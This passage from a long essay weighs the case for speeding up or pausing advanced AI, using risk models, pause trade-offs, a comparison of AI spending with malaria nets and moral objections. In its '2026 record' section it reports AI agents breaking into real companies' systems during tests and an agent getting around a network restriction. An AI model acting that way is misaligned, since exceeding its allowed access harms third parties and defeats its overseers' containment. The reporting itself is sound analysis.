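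Permanently stopping technological development is the worst choice in this model, because if technology stays at a level with some yearly risk, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

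Faster development improves the chance of survival only if the risk eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, though going faster can bring it sooner, which is a loss by Ord's reasoning about end dates. David Thorstad, as described earlier, doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect the risk to fall that far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to give one. They argue that as people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption means less to them and their lives are worth more to them, so they spend more on safety. As the economy grows, risk therefore first rises and then falls, as pollution has in some countries. They add that the prospect of a richer future gives people a reason to be more careful now.

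The result depends on several assumptions, and advocates of faster AI can't take all of them for granted. One is that every kind of progress speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous, while laws and protective tools make it safer on their own schedule. Suppose the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, and protection divides it by the square of time. The chance of surviving forever is then about 14%. If technology speeds up so that the danger grows with time to the power of 1.5, but protection stays on its old schedule, the chance falls to zero. Faster AI is an uneven speed-up of this kind, though it could also speed up some protective tools.

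Another assumption is that the danger comes from living with a technology. As noted earlier, arriving sooner doesn't avoid a risk that comes from creating it. Moving faster makes that risk worse if the yearly danger rises more than in proportion to the number of risky experiments. According to a passage from the 2025 version, quoted in the business commentary 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth then increases this kind of risk, but the safest rate of growth is still above zero. That is a reason not to stop progress for good, but it doesn't show that the present pace of AI is below the safest rate.

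The argument also depends on rich societies spending on safety. In an online discussion of an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that governments may build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse their result. Their model can't settle the political question of whether competition between AI companies and between countries amounts to such a failure.

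### Why speed can add danger

Two papers from November 2026 show that the risk from advanced AI depends heavily on how much time safety researchers have. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the monthly risk of using a powerful AI from the risk of each step to a stronger one. Developing AI more slowly doesn't help by itself, because people face the same steps and spend more months exposed to existing systems. It helps only if researchers use the extra months to learn how to make later systems safer.

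Gan bases his scenario on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all mental tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Gan compares this with a plan in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along the same path. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and over five years customers lose about 13% of the value of the company's services.

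The 8% relies on a guess about how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. To keep the danger near 1% a month, researchers in the scenario have to make the final system 57 times safer. This takes at least 17 months, even if they use all the company's computing power. Gan allows 30 months, the original 18 plus about a year before a rival would catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan can keep the danger near 1% a month and finish within 30 months.

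*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts from the same 75% chance of catastrophe and assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later system to about 36% of what it would have been. A year of research before the dangerous stage would then lower the chance of catastrophe to about 39%, not counting the risk from existing systems during that year. Three quarters of the danger in this scenario comes in the last three months of full-speed development, so a year of research that ended too late to affect those months would achieve much less.

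These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not evidence for them. The papers do establish that the value of extra time depends on how much researchers learn in that time, so someone who expects little from safety research has less reason to support a delay.

Governments and courts need time as well. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that force important, hard-to-reverse decisions. Examples include new weapons, rules on the rights of digital minds, and claims to resources in space. They compare a tenfold speed-up in technology to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have to respond to the same number of inventions with a tenth of the time to think.

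In their sped-up version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

AI advisers could make some of these decisions easier, but some challenges will arise before trustworthy superintelligence exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think agreements to share power are feasible only if people make them before an intelligence explosion. They don't claim that the faster pace would be worse overall than the usual one. But their point matters for Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument because it gives a reason to expect protective institutions to fall behind when technology speeds up. It also gives people a reason to prepare now, which doesn't require delaying AI.

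### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Governments might write rules that create paperwork without reducing the danger, or they might exempt the military, so that work moves to secret programmes with less oversight. A control system strong enough to enforce a pause could make the world more totalitarian, and a pause meant to last a few months might never end.

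A pause that binds only some developers may let less careful ones take the lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the next one, which could catch up in about a year if the leader stopped. After that, a pause by the leader alone would no longer hold back the most advanced AI. The rivals might also be willing to take more risk. A government that fears a nuclear attack faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole, so by Binder's rule it should launch advanced AI sooner, when the risk from AI is still too high for everyone else.

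Circumstances can also worsen during a long pause. One forum commenter guessed that even if the United States were already taking strong action to make AI safe, each year would carry roughly a 1% chance of some shock that would leave AI in worse hands. Binder's *b* ought to include part of that risk, and for someone who counts all future people it could be larger than the risk of extinction from war or disease.

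If companies stop training stronger models but chip factories keep running, unused computing power builds up, which is called a hardware overhang. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a company would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. Bostrom warns that AI could improve explosively when the pause ends, and that the world would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In the extreme case, a pause could last until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, which no government could control.

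But Gan's plan uses the same growth in computing power to make AI safer. A company that normally spends half its computing power on stronger models can, after a year's delay, follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power, which leaves far more for safety research. The extra chips help if a rule keeps the company to the old pace, but they are dangerous if it uses them all to catch up. A pause agreement that doesn't cover what happens afterward therefore has an important gap.

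Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list. Some exclude each other, since a pause can't both fail to happen and become permanent, and others are arguments for a better pause. The list applies most to early and poorly enforced pauses. He also says that calls for a pause could do good even if they fail, for instance by increasing funding for safety.

### The record of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested whether AI companies' safety measures were keeping up with development. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's incident report and press coverage indicate that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

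Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training. OpenAI responded with a broader pause and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

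These events are good evidence that containment had fallen behind what the agents could do. They also show that leading companies can stop training or hold back a model while competing hard, which many people had doubted. OpenAI's first pause did not prevent the September incident, so either two weeks was too short to fix the problem or the company fixed a different problem.

It is harder to say that speed caused these failures. Carelessness could lead a company to misconfigure a test at any pace, and a company could avoid the mistake by taking care without slowing down. Researchers also learned about these failures by working with powerful agents, which fits Bostrom's expectation that safety work goes faster once the systems exist. Anthropic's response included halting external tests of its models' hacking abilities, so a pause can also interrupt the work that reveals danger. Breaking into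 a company's computers is far less serious than ending civilisation, and nobody can work out the chance of such a catastrophe from a few break-ins.

### How much risk a delay removes

Matthew Barnett, who argued that AI successors might be valuable too, doubts that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount, though he acknowledges that he has said little to justify this. In reply, a forum commenter guessed that a well-timed, safety-focused pause of five years or less could cut the risk by about half because it would greatly increase total safety work.

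Under Binder's rule, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how fast it lowers the risk. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk. If a five-year pause halves the risk, the chance of a good launch rises from 80% to 90%, a proportional gain of about 2.4% a year. That is three times the yearly death rate and more than 30 times the background risk based on Ord's figures, so the pause is worthwhile whether we count only existing people or all future people too. If the pause lowers the risk only from 20% to 19%, the gain is about 0.25% a year. The pause is then worse on balance for existing people, but still worthwhile if we count all future people. For existing people, the pause breaks even if it cuts the risk by about three percentage points over the five years.

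The starting level of risk matters too. If the risk is only 2%, halving it over five years lowers it by about 0.2 percentage points a year. That is too little to make a pause worthwhile for existing people, even though the commenter is right about how much it would reduce the risk.

Existing people could also lose less from a delay than these calculations suggest. Another forum commenter favoured waiting about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability, while using controlled systems at or below the level of top experts. If those systems helped prevent deaths during the wait, a smaller gain in safety would justify each year of delay. The commenter also thought that massive investment in safety could substantially reduce the risk with little delay.

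## Spending on faster AI compared with spending on health and poverty

How spending on faster AI compares with spending on a malaria programme depends on marginal leverage, which is how much earlier advanced AI arrives because of one extra unit of money or effort. It does not depend on the value of the whole transition to advanced AI, because a donor with $100 million cannot bring that about. In 2026 four American companies planned to invest more than 7,000 times that amount, largely in AI, without the donor's help.

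Confusing the average cost of saving a life with the cost of saving one more can make AI look like a bargain. Suppose, with invented figures, that advanced AI costs $10 trillion to develop and then prevents all 62 million of the world's yearly deaths for 50 years. That is about $3,200 per life saved, less than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. But this figure is an average over everybody's spending. It would help someone decide whether the world should have advanced AI at all, and no donor or health ministry is making that decision.

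### What $100 million buys

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the investment plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. At the end of October 2026, they came to between $720 billion and $740 billion for the year. If $725 billion buys a year's progress towards advanced AI, an extra $100 million buys 1/7,250 of a year's progress, or about 1.2 hours.

Roughly 170,000 people die each day. If every death stopped the moment advanced AI arrived, getting it 1.2 hours sooner would save about 8,600 people, at a cost of $11,700 each.

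The charity evaluator GiveWell reports in *Our Top Charities* that the average cost of saving a life through its top-rated programmes in 2022 to 2024 ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. At those prices, $100 million would save between 18,000 and 29,000 people, two to three times as many as the faster AI would.

More recent grants give similar figures. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Other funders pay part of the cost of handing out the nets, so the full cost per death prevented is somewhat higher. GiveWell's *All Categories Blogs* estimates that the $427 million GiveWell directed in 2025 will save 86,000 lives, at about $5,000 each. At that rate, $100 million would save about 20,000 people.

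The AI side of this comparison is very generous because it assumes that advanced AI would prevent every car crash and heart attack in every country from its first hour. If the lag described earlier means that speeding up AI by a given amount brings its benefits forward by only a third as much, the figure falls from 8,600 to about 2,900.

Counting only deaths leaves out the benefit to everyone else, who would reach a better life 1.2 hours sooner. Across 8.2 billion people, that adds up to 1.1 million years. If a year after a good intelligence explosion is worth ten years now, the gain equals about 10 million years of life at today's standard.

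But the children saved by health programmes would get the better life too. Suppose advanced AI arrives in ten years and makes life ten times as good without making it any longer. A child who would otherwise have died, and who now lives for 60 years, gets ten ordinary years and 50 better ones, together worth 510 ordinary years. For 20,000 children that also comes to about 10 million years, so the two ways of spending the money do about equally well. If AI also stopped people dying, health spending would do more good again, since it would keep more than twice as many people alive to enjoy a very long life.

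The gap is much wider for a ministry responsible for its own citizens. In a country of 20 million people with an average death rate, getting AI 1.2 hours sooner would save about 21 lives. The same money would save about 20,000 if spent on programmes that save lives as cheaply as GiveWell's, provided the country still had enough people who needed them.

### More leverage, diminishing returns and harm

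The 1.2-hour figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The table shows how this would change the number of lives saved, still assuming that all deaths stop when AI arrives safely.

| How the $100 million works | AI arrives sooner by | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A year's spending buys a year's progress | 1.2 hours | 8,600 |
| Ten times that leverage | 12 hours | 86,000 |
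| A tenth of that leverage | 7 minutes | 860 |
| Progress grows with the square root of spending | 36 minutes | 4,300 |
| A year's spending buys a year's progress, but a year of haste adds a 1% risk of killing everyone | 1.2 hours | −2,700 |
| Ten times that leverage, with the same risk from haste | 12 hours | −27,000 |
| Health programmes at GiveWell's prices | – | 18,000 to 29,000 |

If spending on faster AI had ten times the leverage and added no danger, it would clearly do more good than health programmes. Two to three times the leverage would be enough to match them. Someone who favours speed might hope to find such leverage in a neglected line of research, and $100 million spent well could conceivably bring AI forward by a day.

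Such opportunities are probably rare. The four companies together spend about $2 billion a day. If any of them knew how to gain a day for $100 million, it would probably have done so already. The most likely exceptions are ideas that rivals could copy immediately, because a company has less reason to fund those.

An intelligence explosion doesn't multiply the time gained by speeding up AI. If progress depends only on how good AI software already is, a push that puts the world an hour ahead today leaves it an hour ahead at every later stage. The gap in what AI can do grows, because AI improves more in an hour once progress is fast, but patients still get their treatment only an hour sooner. A later shortage of power stations could shrink the lead.

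Because of diminishing returns, an extra dollar buys less progress than the average dollar. If doubling all spending would make progress only about 40% faster, as in the square-root row, an extra dollar buys half as much. Sometimes it might buy almost none. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Another $100 million from a donor would not have made the suppliers deliver sooner.

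Getting AI sooner may also do harm. If arriving a year sooner adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills everyone, arriving 1.2 hours sooner adds about 1 in 725,000. Across 8.2 billion people, that is an expected loss of 11,300 lives, more than the 8,600 saved by the earlier arrival. The expected losses and savings are equal if arriving a year sooner adds about 0.76 percentage points, which matches the percentage of people who die each year anyway. Someone who thinks arriving a year sooner is equally likely to add no risk or two percentage points should use the average of one point.

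If haste does harm on balance, more leverage makes the donation worse. But if getting advanced AI a year sooner lowered the risk by one point, as it might by shortening a dangerous period, the $100 million would save nearly 20,000 lives and roughly match the health programmes.

### Why an explosion can make helping now worth more

A child saved from malaria may live long enough to get the much longer life that advanced AI could bring, which lowers the cost of each year of life saved. Saving her for $5,000 costs about $83 a year if she lives another 60 years, but about $7 per expected year if she has a 50% chance of living another 1,400 years, as the section on people alive today assumed.

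She does have to live long enough. GiveWell estimates that 8.4% of children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo die before their fifth birthday, and that malaria contributes to over half of those deaths. That rate is terrible, but it also means that most children protected from malaria by nets should still be alive in a decade or two.

The same reasoning changes which patients seem most worth treating. Health economists usually count the years a treatment is likely to add, so curing a five-year-old scores much higher than keeping a 75-year-old woman alive for another five years. If treatments for ageing arrived within those five years, both could gain centuries of life. Cheap blood-pressure pills for old people would then be among the best things a donor could buy. The argument holds only if the new treatments arrive in time and reach these patients, and neither is certain.

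A bad intelligence explosion would reduce the value of saving a life now. If AI kills everyone in ten years, a child saved today gets ten more years instead of 60, and each year costs $500 instead of $83. That is still far less than the tens of thousands of pounds England's health service pays for one year of good health. Even a donor who expected this outcome and could do nothing to prevent it would have reason to keep buying bed nets.

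### Extra income and the Ramsey rule

Cash for poor families works differently, because an extra dollar means less to people as they get richer. Economists use a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey to compare income at different times:

discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth

Pure time preference is how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later. The symbol η measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, as γ does in Jones's model of AI risk. If η is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 35% as much to someone whose income has doubled as it was before.

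Suppose η is 1.5 and pure time preference is zero. After ten years of 2% annual growth, people are about a fifth richer, and an extra dollar does 74% as much good as it would today. With 30% annual growth, an extra dollar in ten years does only about 1% as much good if growth compounds continuously, as the usual form of the rule assumes, or about 2% if it compounds once a year.

Expecting very fast growth is therefore a reason to give money to poor people now. If a donor instead invested the money for ten years and it also grew by 30% a year, it would be about 14 times as large, but each dollar would do only about 2% as much good. The donation would then achieve about 27% of what giving today would have achieved. To break even, the investment would have to grow by about 48% a year.

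Growth in the formula has to mean growth in the recipients' own incomes. If AI makes Californians 30% richer each year while a farmer in Malawi gains 2%, an extra dollar for the farmer in ten years is still worth 74% of one today. If the poor are going to stay poor, the argument for giving to them immediately is weaker, but they also have less to gain from getting AI sooner.

None of this applies to survival. A dollar matters less to someone who already has many, but later growth can't make a child's death in 2027 matter less, because she had only one life. In Jones's models, discussed in the previous section, people value their lives more highly as they get richer. A donor may still give less weight to saving lives in the future because the programme might no longer be needed, or because a catastrophe might kill the people it saved. These reasons depend on how likely those events are, not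 on income growth.

Economists haven't settled how to combine the two kinds of benefit. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, commissioned by GiveWell, draws on consultations with 15 experts and stakeholders. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) collected three outside assessments of the review in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The assessors generally supported a pure time preference of zero, but disagreements remained about η and about whether to discount health benefits.

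### Whether GiveWell should expect AI sooner

In 2022 a critic argued on the EA Forum that GiveWell was ignoring AI by accident. At the time, GiveWell discounted future benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance that some major change would make a programme's later effects irrelevant. The critic reasoned that an even chance of advanced AI arriving by 2040 would alone justify a discount of 3.8% a year. Raising the total discount rate to 7% would make deworming charities about 45% less cost-effective, because much of their estimated benefit comes from higher earnings when the treated children grow up.

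Some people now expect advanced AI much sooner. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, thinks it plausible that there is at least a 50% chance of it arriving within six years. By the critic's method, that is about 11% a year.

Readers of the 2022 post made two good objections. The poorest countries might not feel the effects of advanced AI until years after it arrives, and AI might make a life saved today worth more. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a single higher discount rate to everything. A higher rate makes sense for a programme that raises earnings in 2045, but much less sense for one that prevents a death in 2027.

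In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, the researcher Tristan Cook models spending on fast programmes, such as pain relief, which help at once but have little lasting effect, and slow ones, such as education, whose benefits continue for years. In his example, the best fast programmes do five times as much good as the slow ones in the first year but only a quarter as much over the long run. When he moves the median arrival of advanced AI from 2040 to 2030, the best plan includes more spending on fast programmes. He also allows for a year's warning, during which donors would spend all their remaining money on fast programmes.

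Cook says that he made the model for illustration and that it is sensitive to its inputs. The model assumes that slow programmes do no good after advanced AI arrives, because by then everyone is either rich or dead. That assumption is wrong for a school in a country that AI takes 20 years to transform.

Another model concerns small donors who give to a charity that a large foundation would have funded anyway. Their gifts leave the foundation with more money for later years. If the foundation plans to spend evenly over 20 years and AI makes the remainder useless after ten, only half of the money the small donors freed up helps anyone. With forecasts that put the median arrival of such AI at 2039 and a guess at how fast one large foundation would spend, small gifts to GiveWell's top charities came out 55% as effective as they first appeared. The discount shrinks if the foundation speeds up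 its giving, as that foundation did in 2026.

A third forum model, of a fund for AI safety research, produces a much slower spending schedule. With advanced AI expected around 2050, spending under the best plan peaked at about 3% of the fund a year. A median estimate of ten years until advanced AI raised the peak only to 5%. One reason is that the model counts money left over after a good outcome as valuable. Donors who expect plenty for everyone, and so little use for their savings, would want to spend faster.

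### Why one large funder is giving sooner

Coefficient Giving, which works with the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. In July it raised this to $1 billion. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the main reason is that Coefficient Giving expects other donors to have much more money soon. It wants to save lives now, while that is cheaper, and to help charities grow in time to use the extra money.

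AI is a secondary reason to spend sooner. The organisation expects that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that it would need less aid. If a global health budget is fixed, a higher chance of advanced AI and an earlier arrival are both reasons to spend the money sooner. Like the biologist's reasoning in the first section, this is about when to spend a health budget, not how large it should be.

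The extra money will buy a little less per dollar. Coefficient Giving halved the standard for its global health grants and will now fund a programme that provides a year of healthy life for $100. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell lowered its threshold from eight times its benchmark to six, which may allow about $90 million in grants it would otherwise have turned down.

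Dalva objected on a forum that the $1 billion would do more good over ten years in AI, biosecurity or other fields. Someone replied that the funder has far more than $1 billion to give, so the commitment may not have taken money from those fields. Readers asked Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, why anyone who expects advanced AI so soon would stay in another field. He said he had been asking himself the same thing, but that grantmakers know their existing fields best and might be worse at AI grantmaking than people who already work at AI nonprofits.

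Arguments like these mix up two claims that *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, a 2025 forum essay, tries to separate. One is that AI will make other work pointless, because it will solve the problems, kill everyone or upset every plan. The other is that other work is as useful as ever but AI matters more. The essay replies to the first claim by pointing out that five years of gains are worth having even if AI then solves the problem, and that laws, habits and vested interests may delay solutions that AI has already found.

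A critic answered that few people rely on the first claim and that the second is enough to justify moving money to AI. This is fair criticism of the essay, but the second claim depends on what the money would achieve in AI. It is much easier to defend for safety research than for faster AI, which came out worse than malaria nets in the main example above.

### Programmes that pay off within a few years

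Someone who expects advanced AI soon should look at when a programme's benefits arrive. An insecticide-treated bed net protects a family for about three years. Schooling or deworming may not raise anyone's income for a decade, but the gain can then last for 40 years. The table shows the average share of benefits that would arrive before advanced AI, if the chance of AI arriving is the same every year.

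| Even chance of advanced AI within | Net that works for 3 years | Higher earnings in years 10 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 82% | 4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 38% |

If advanced AI arrives soon, a programme that relies on raising earnings decades from now is worth funding only if it is very cheap or also does good immediately. Bed nets, vaccines, vitamin A and treatment for severe malnutrition lose little of their value. Cash transfers also keep most of theirs, because a family can eat better the same week it receives the money.

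The programme's schedule matters as well as how long each net lasts. GiveWell's Congolese grant dates from May 2026, but charities will hand out the nets between 2027 and 2029, so the last ones may still be in use in 2032. GiveWell also plans to give at least $2.5 billion for malaria between 2027 and 2032, according to its blog. If advanced AI did transform health in poor countries by 2030, some of that money would come too late to be useful. Money for this year's malaria season is much less likely to come too late.

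Some slow programmes could become more valuable. Conrad gives the example of preparing governments to approve meat grown from cells, which would matter more if AI suddenly made such meat cheap to produce. The equivalent in health would be preparing drug regulators to assess many new medicines and clinics to deliver them. Such projects would be useful even if AI came later than expected, and he argues that grantmakers should look for more of them.

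### Where faster AI costs people now

Faster AI may already be making it harder for young people to get a first job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, tracks employment using American payroll records. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is now 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs, compared with 13% a year earlier. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) adds that employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not cut their pay. Employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by 10% in the rest.

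The researchers cannot tell how much of the gap, if any, AI caused, as InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) reports. The gap narrows when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. But it remains when they exclude technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They found no general loss of jobs.

If AI is responsible for young workers losing jobs, getting it sooner brings those losses forward along with the benefits, and gives schools and governments less time to prepare. A government could use some of the gains to compensate these workers, but that wouldn't happen automatically. Most of them are not in the families who need malaria nets, so donations to malaria programmes don't help most of them.

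AI data centres can also compete with households for electricity. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, enough for roughly 800,000 American homes. Where new power stations and lines can't keep up with demand, this competition raises prices. Poorer households suffer most because they spend a larger share of their income on energy. How much they pay depends largely on whether regulators charge the cost of new lines to the data centre or to everyone on the grid.

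Five large technology companies doubled their capital spending to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). The increase suggests how quickly demand for power can grow, while a transmission line often takes many years to plan and build. However, the figure covers much more than electricity and doesn't show how electricity bills changed.

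Building AI faster also makes climate promises harder to keep. In 2020, Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. A one-gigawatt data centre that runs on gas adds about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A company that can wait for clean power avoids most of this, but one that wants electricity immediately may have to burn gas and either pay for carbon removal later or break its promise.

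The competition for charitable money is easier to measure. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to AI safety, security and related work at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. The funder's global health giving also grew in 2026, so it did not cut health giving to fund the AI work. But at its new standard of $100 per healthy year, $1 billion for AI safety could instead have bought up to 10 million healthy years.

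Most of that money is meant to make AI safer rather than faster, which makes it easier to justify. If the 8.2 billion people now alive have an average of 40 years left, they have 328 billion years in total. Spending $1 billion on safety beats health programmes at the $100 standard if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 1 in 33,000. No one can measure such a small change, but it is not absurd to hope that a billion dollars would achieve it. On the main assumption, spending the same sum on faster AI would bring AI forward by at most 12 hours, and might raise the risk of it killing everyone.

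### Where the two don't compete

Most of the money for data centres would never have gone to clinics. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies in the Financial Express report cut share buybacks by 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, while dividends rose slightly. Shareholders were therefore the first to give up money for AI. If the companies had built less, shareholders would have been richer, but few would have spent the money on health programmes such as vitamin A supplements, and malaria would have continued much as before.

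Aid cuts do not pay for AI either. GiveWell reports that around $50 million of its grants in the first half of 2026 went to filling gaps left by government cuts to foreign aid. Those governments did not give the savings to AI companies, and restoring the aid would not reduce the number of chips in data centres. More than four million young children still die each year in poorer countries, mostly from preventable causes. Someone who opposes helping them because AI is coming needs to name the AI project that would get the money instead.

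Faster AI competes directly with health and poverty work when one person or institution has to choose where to put its time or money. An engineer can't work full-time at both an AI company and a health charity, and a finance ministry that gives a data centre a tax break has less left for hospitals. In those cases the calculation at the start of this section applies, with the engineer's or the ministry's figures in place of the $100 million.

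Money from AI may even fund a lot of health work. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the funder's chief executive says stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to about $40 billion a year in new giving if donors spend 10% of their assets annually. That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, though nobody knows how much would go to global health.

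The expected money might also never arrive. Coefficient Giving warns in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that it depends on extremely volatile assets and on how much of their value donors choose to give away. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell more than 5.8% in October 2026 as investors began to doubt that AI spending would pay off quickly enough. A deeper fall could slow the building of data centres and leave malaria programmes short of money they had planned on.

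## Moral objections to giving up present welfare for speed

Even if $100 million spent on faster AI saved more people than the same money spent on malaria nets, contrary to the calculations in the previous section, it could still be wrong to take the money away from the nets. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs. Premise 6 of the claim is that no rule of this kind protects people who would be made worse off now to get advanced AI sooner.

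### Imposing a risk on everyone

A company that launches superintelligent AI would risk everyone's life, and most people would have had no say, whereas a patient who chooses risky heart surgery risks her own life for a benefit she wants. One forum commenter complained that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's wishes and has a social planner decide when to operate. A doctor may not force a dangerous operation on someone who has refused its benefit, and another commenter pointed out that many people don't want radically longer lives and regard the pursuit of immortality as hubris.

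Defenders of speed can reply that nobody can avoid imposing risks on others. Drivers and power stations endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and delaying AI would leave some cancer patients to die without their consent. If everyone affected had a veto, nobody could launch advanced AI or postpone it. A more workable test is whether a risk is in each person's interest, given what people know beforehand. A vaccine that very rarely kills a child passes this test if every child is much safer with it than without it.

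An early launch fails this test because the old and the young have different interests, and neither can consent for the other. With the earlier figures of a 20% risk today and 7% in ten years, a healthy 20-year-old has an 80% chance of reaching the long life if the launch is today and about 92% if it is in ten years. For an 80-year-old with an even chance of living another decade, the chances are 80% and about 47%.

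The objection counts heavily against letting a few developers decide, particularly when they would collect much of the profit. It doesn't show that waiting is right, since the 80-year-old could complain about waiting too. It limits the claim by requiring a decision from institutions that answer to the people at risk, and reaching that decision would cause some delay.

### Trading most lives for a few long ones

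A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows readers to treat the risk of doom as the expected share of humanity that dies. Starting from that footnote, a critic in the paper's forum discussion imagined killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Of 8.2 billion people, 246 million would survive and live a total of 344 billion years, compared with 328 billion if everyone lived an average of 40 more years. By the standard of Bostrom's simplest model, the killing would be slightly better.

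Almost everyone would be horrified by a deal that was certain to kill all but 246 million people. The critic argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the 246 million survivors could have children and carry on much of what people value. Anyone who rejects the certain killing and cares even slightly about future generations should then reject the gamble too.

Bostrom answered that his simplest model leaves out much that matters. He added that there may be reasons to distinguish between a lottery in which someone kills part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the outcomes are equally good by some measure. The lottery would also give people equal chances but very unequal results, which some egalitarians object to.

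The critic replied that Bostrom's later models have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best plan in the basic timing model is to launch when it reaches 32%, which as a share of humanity is 2.6 billion people. With the actual death rate of 0.76% a year, the same formula gives a launch risk of about 12%, or still nearly a billion people.

Bostrom's point about equality is weak. Everyone is equal if everyone dies, but hardly anybody would prefer that to two thirds surviving. His point about killing is stronger, though it helps governments more than companies. A government that doesn't stop AI research may only be allowing progress to continue, but a company that launches the system is acting, and if the system kills people, the company shares responsibility for killing them.

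The critic's argument allows some gambles with lives, as the vaccine example shows, but it defeats any argument for speed based only on a higher average lifespan, because an average can rise while most people lose everything.

### Harming people and failing to save them

Matthew Barnett thinks people who want to slow AI down are the ones doing harm. In a forum exchange, he wrote that if he had cancer and someone kept the cure from arriving in time to save him, that person would have harmed him, whatever they chose to call it. His critic disagreed, arguing that a scientist who retires a year before she would have found the cure fails to help, as does an agency that turns down her grant. The critic added that her would-be patients can't sue either of them, but could sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer.

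Barnett responded with the example of a surgeon held at gunpoint. He argued that whoever stops the operation by force harms the patient, and that a government harms patients in the same way when it stops AI companies from speeding up medicine. The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient, but denied that the use of force explains why. A surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, the critic argued, without using any force. And someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people she might one day have cured.

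The critic later conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, and that the dispute was about who is responsible for it. The critic preferred to say that delay has a cost in lives. The wording matters because most people demand a stronger justification for harming someone than for failing to help. Barnett thought lawsuits were irrelevant, since the patients die either way.

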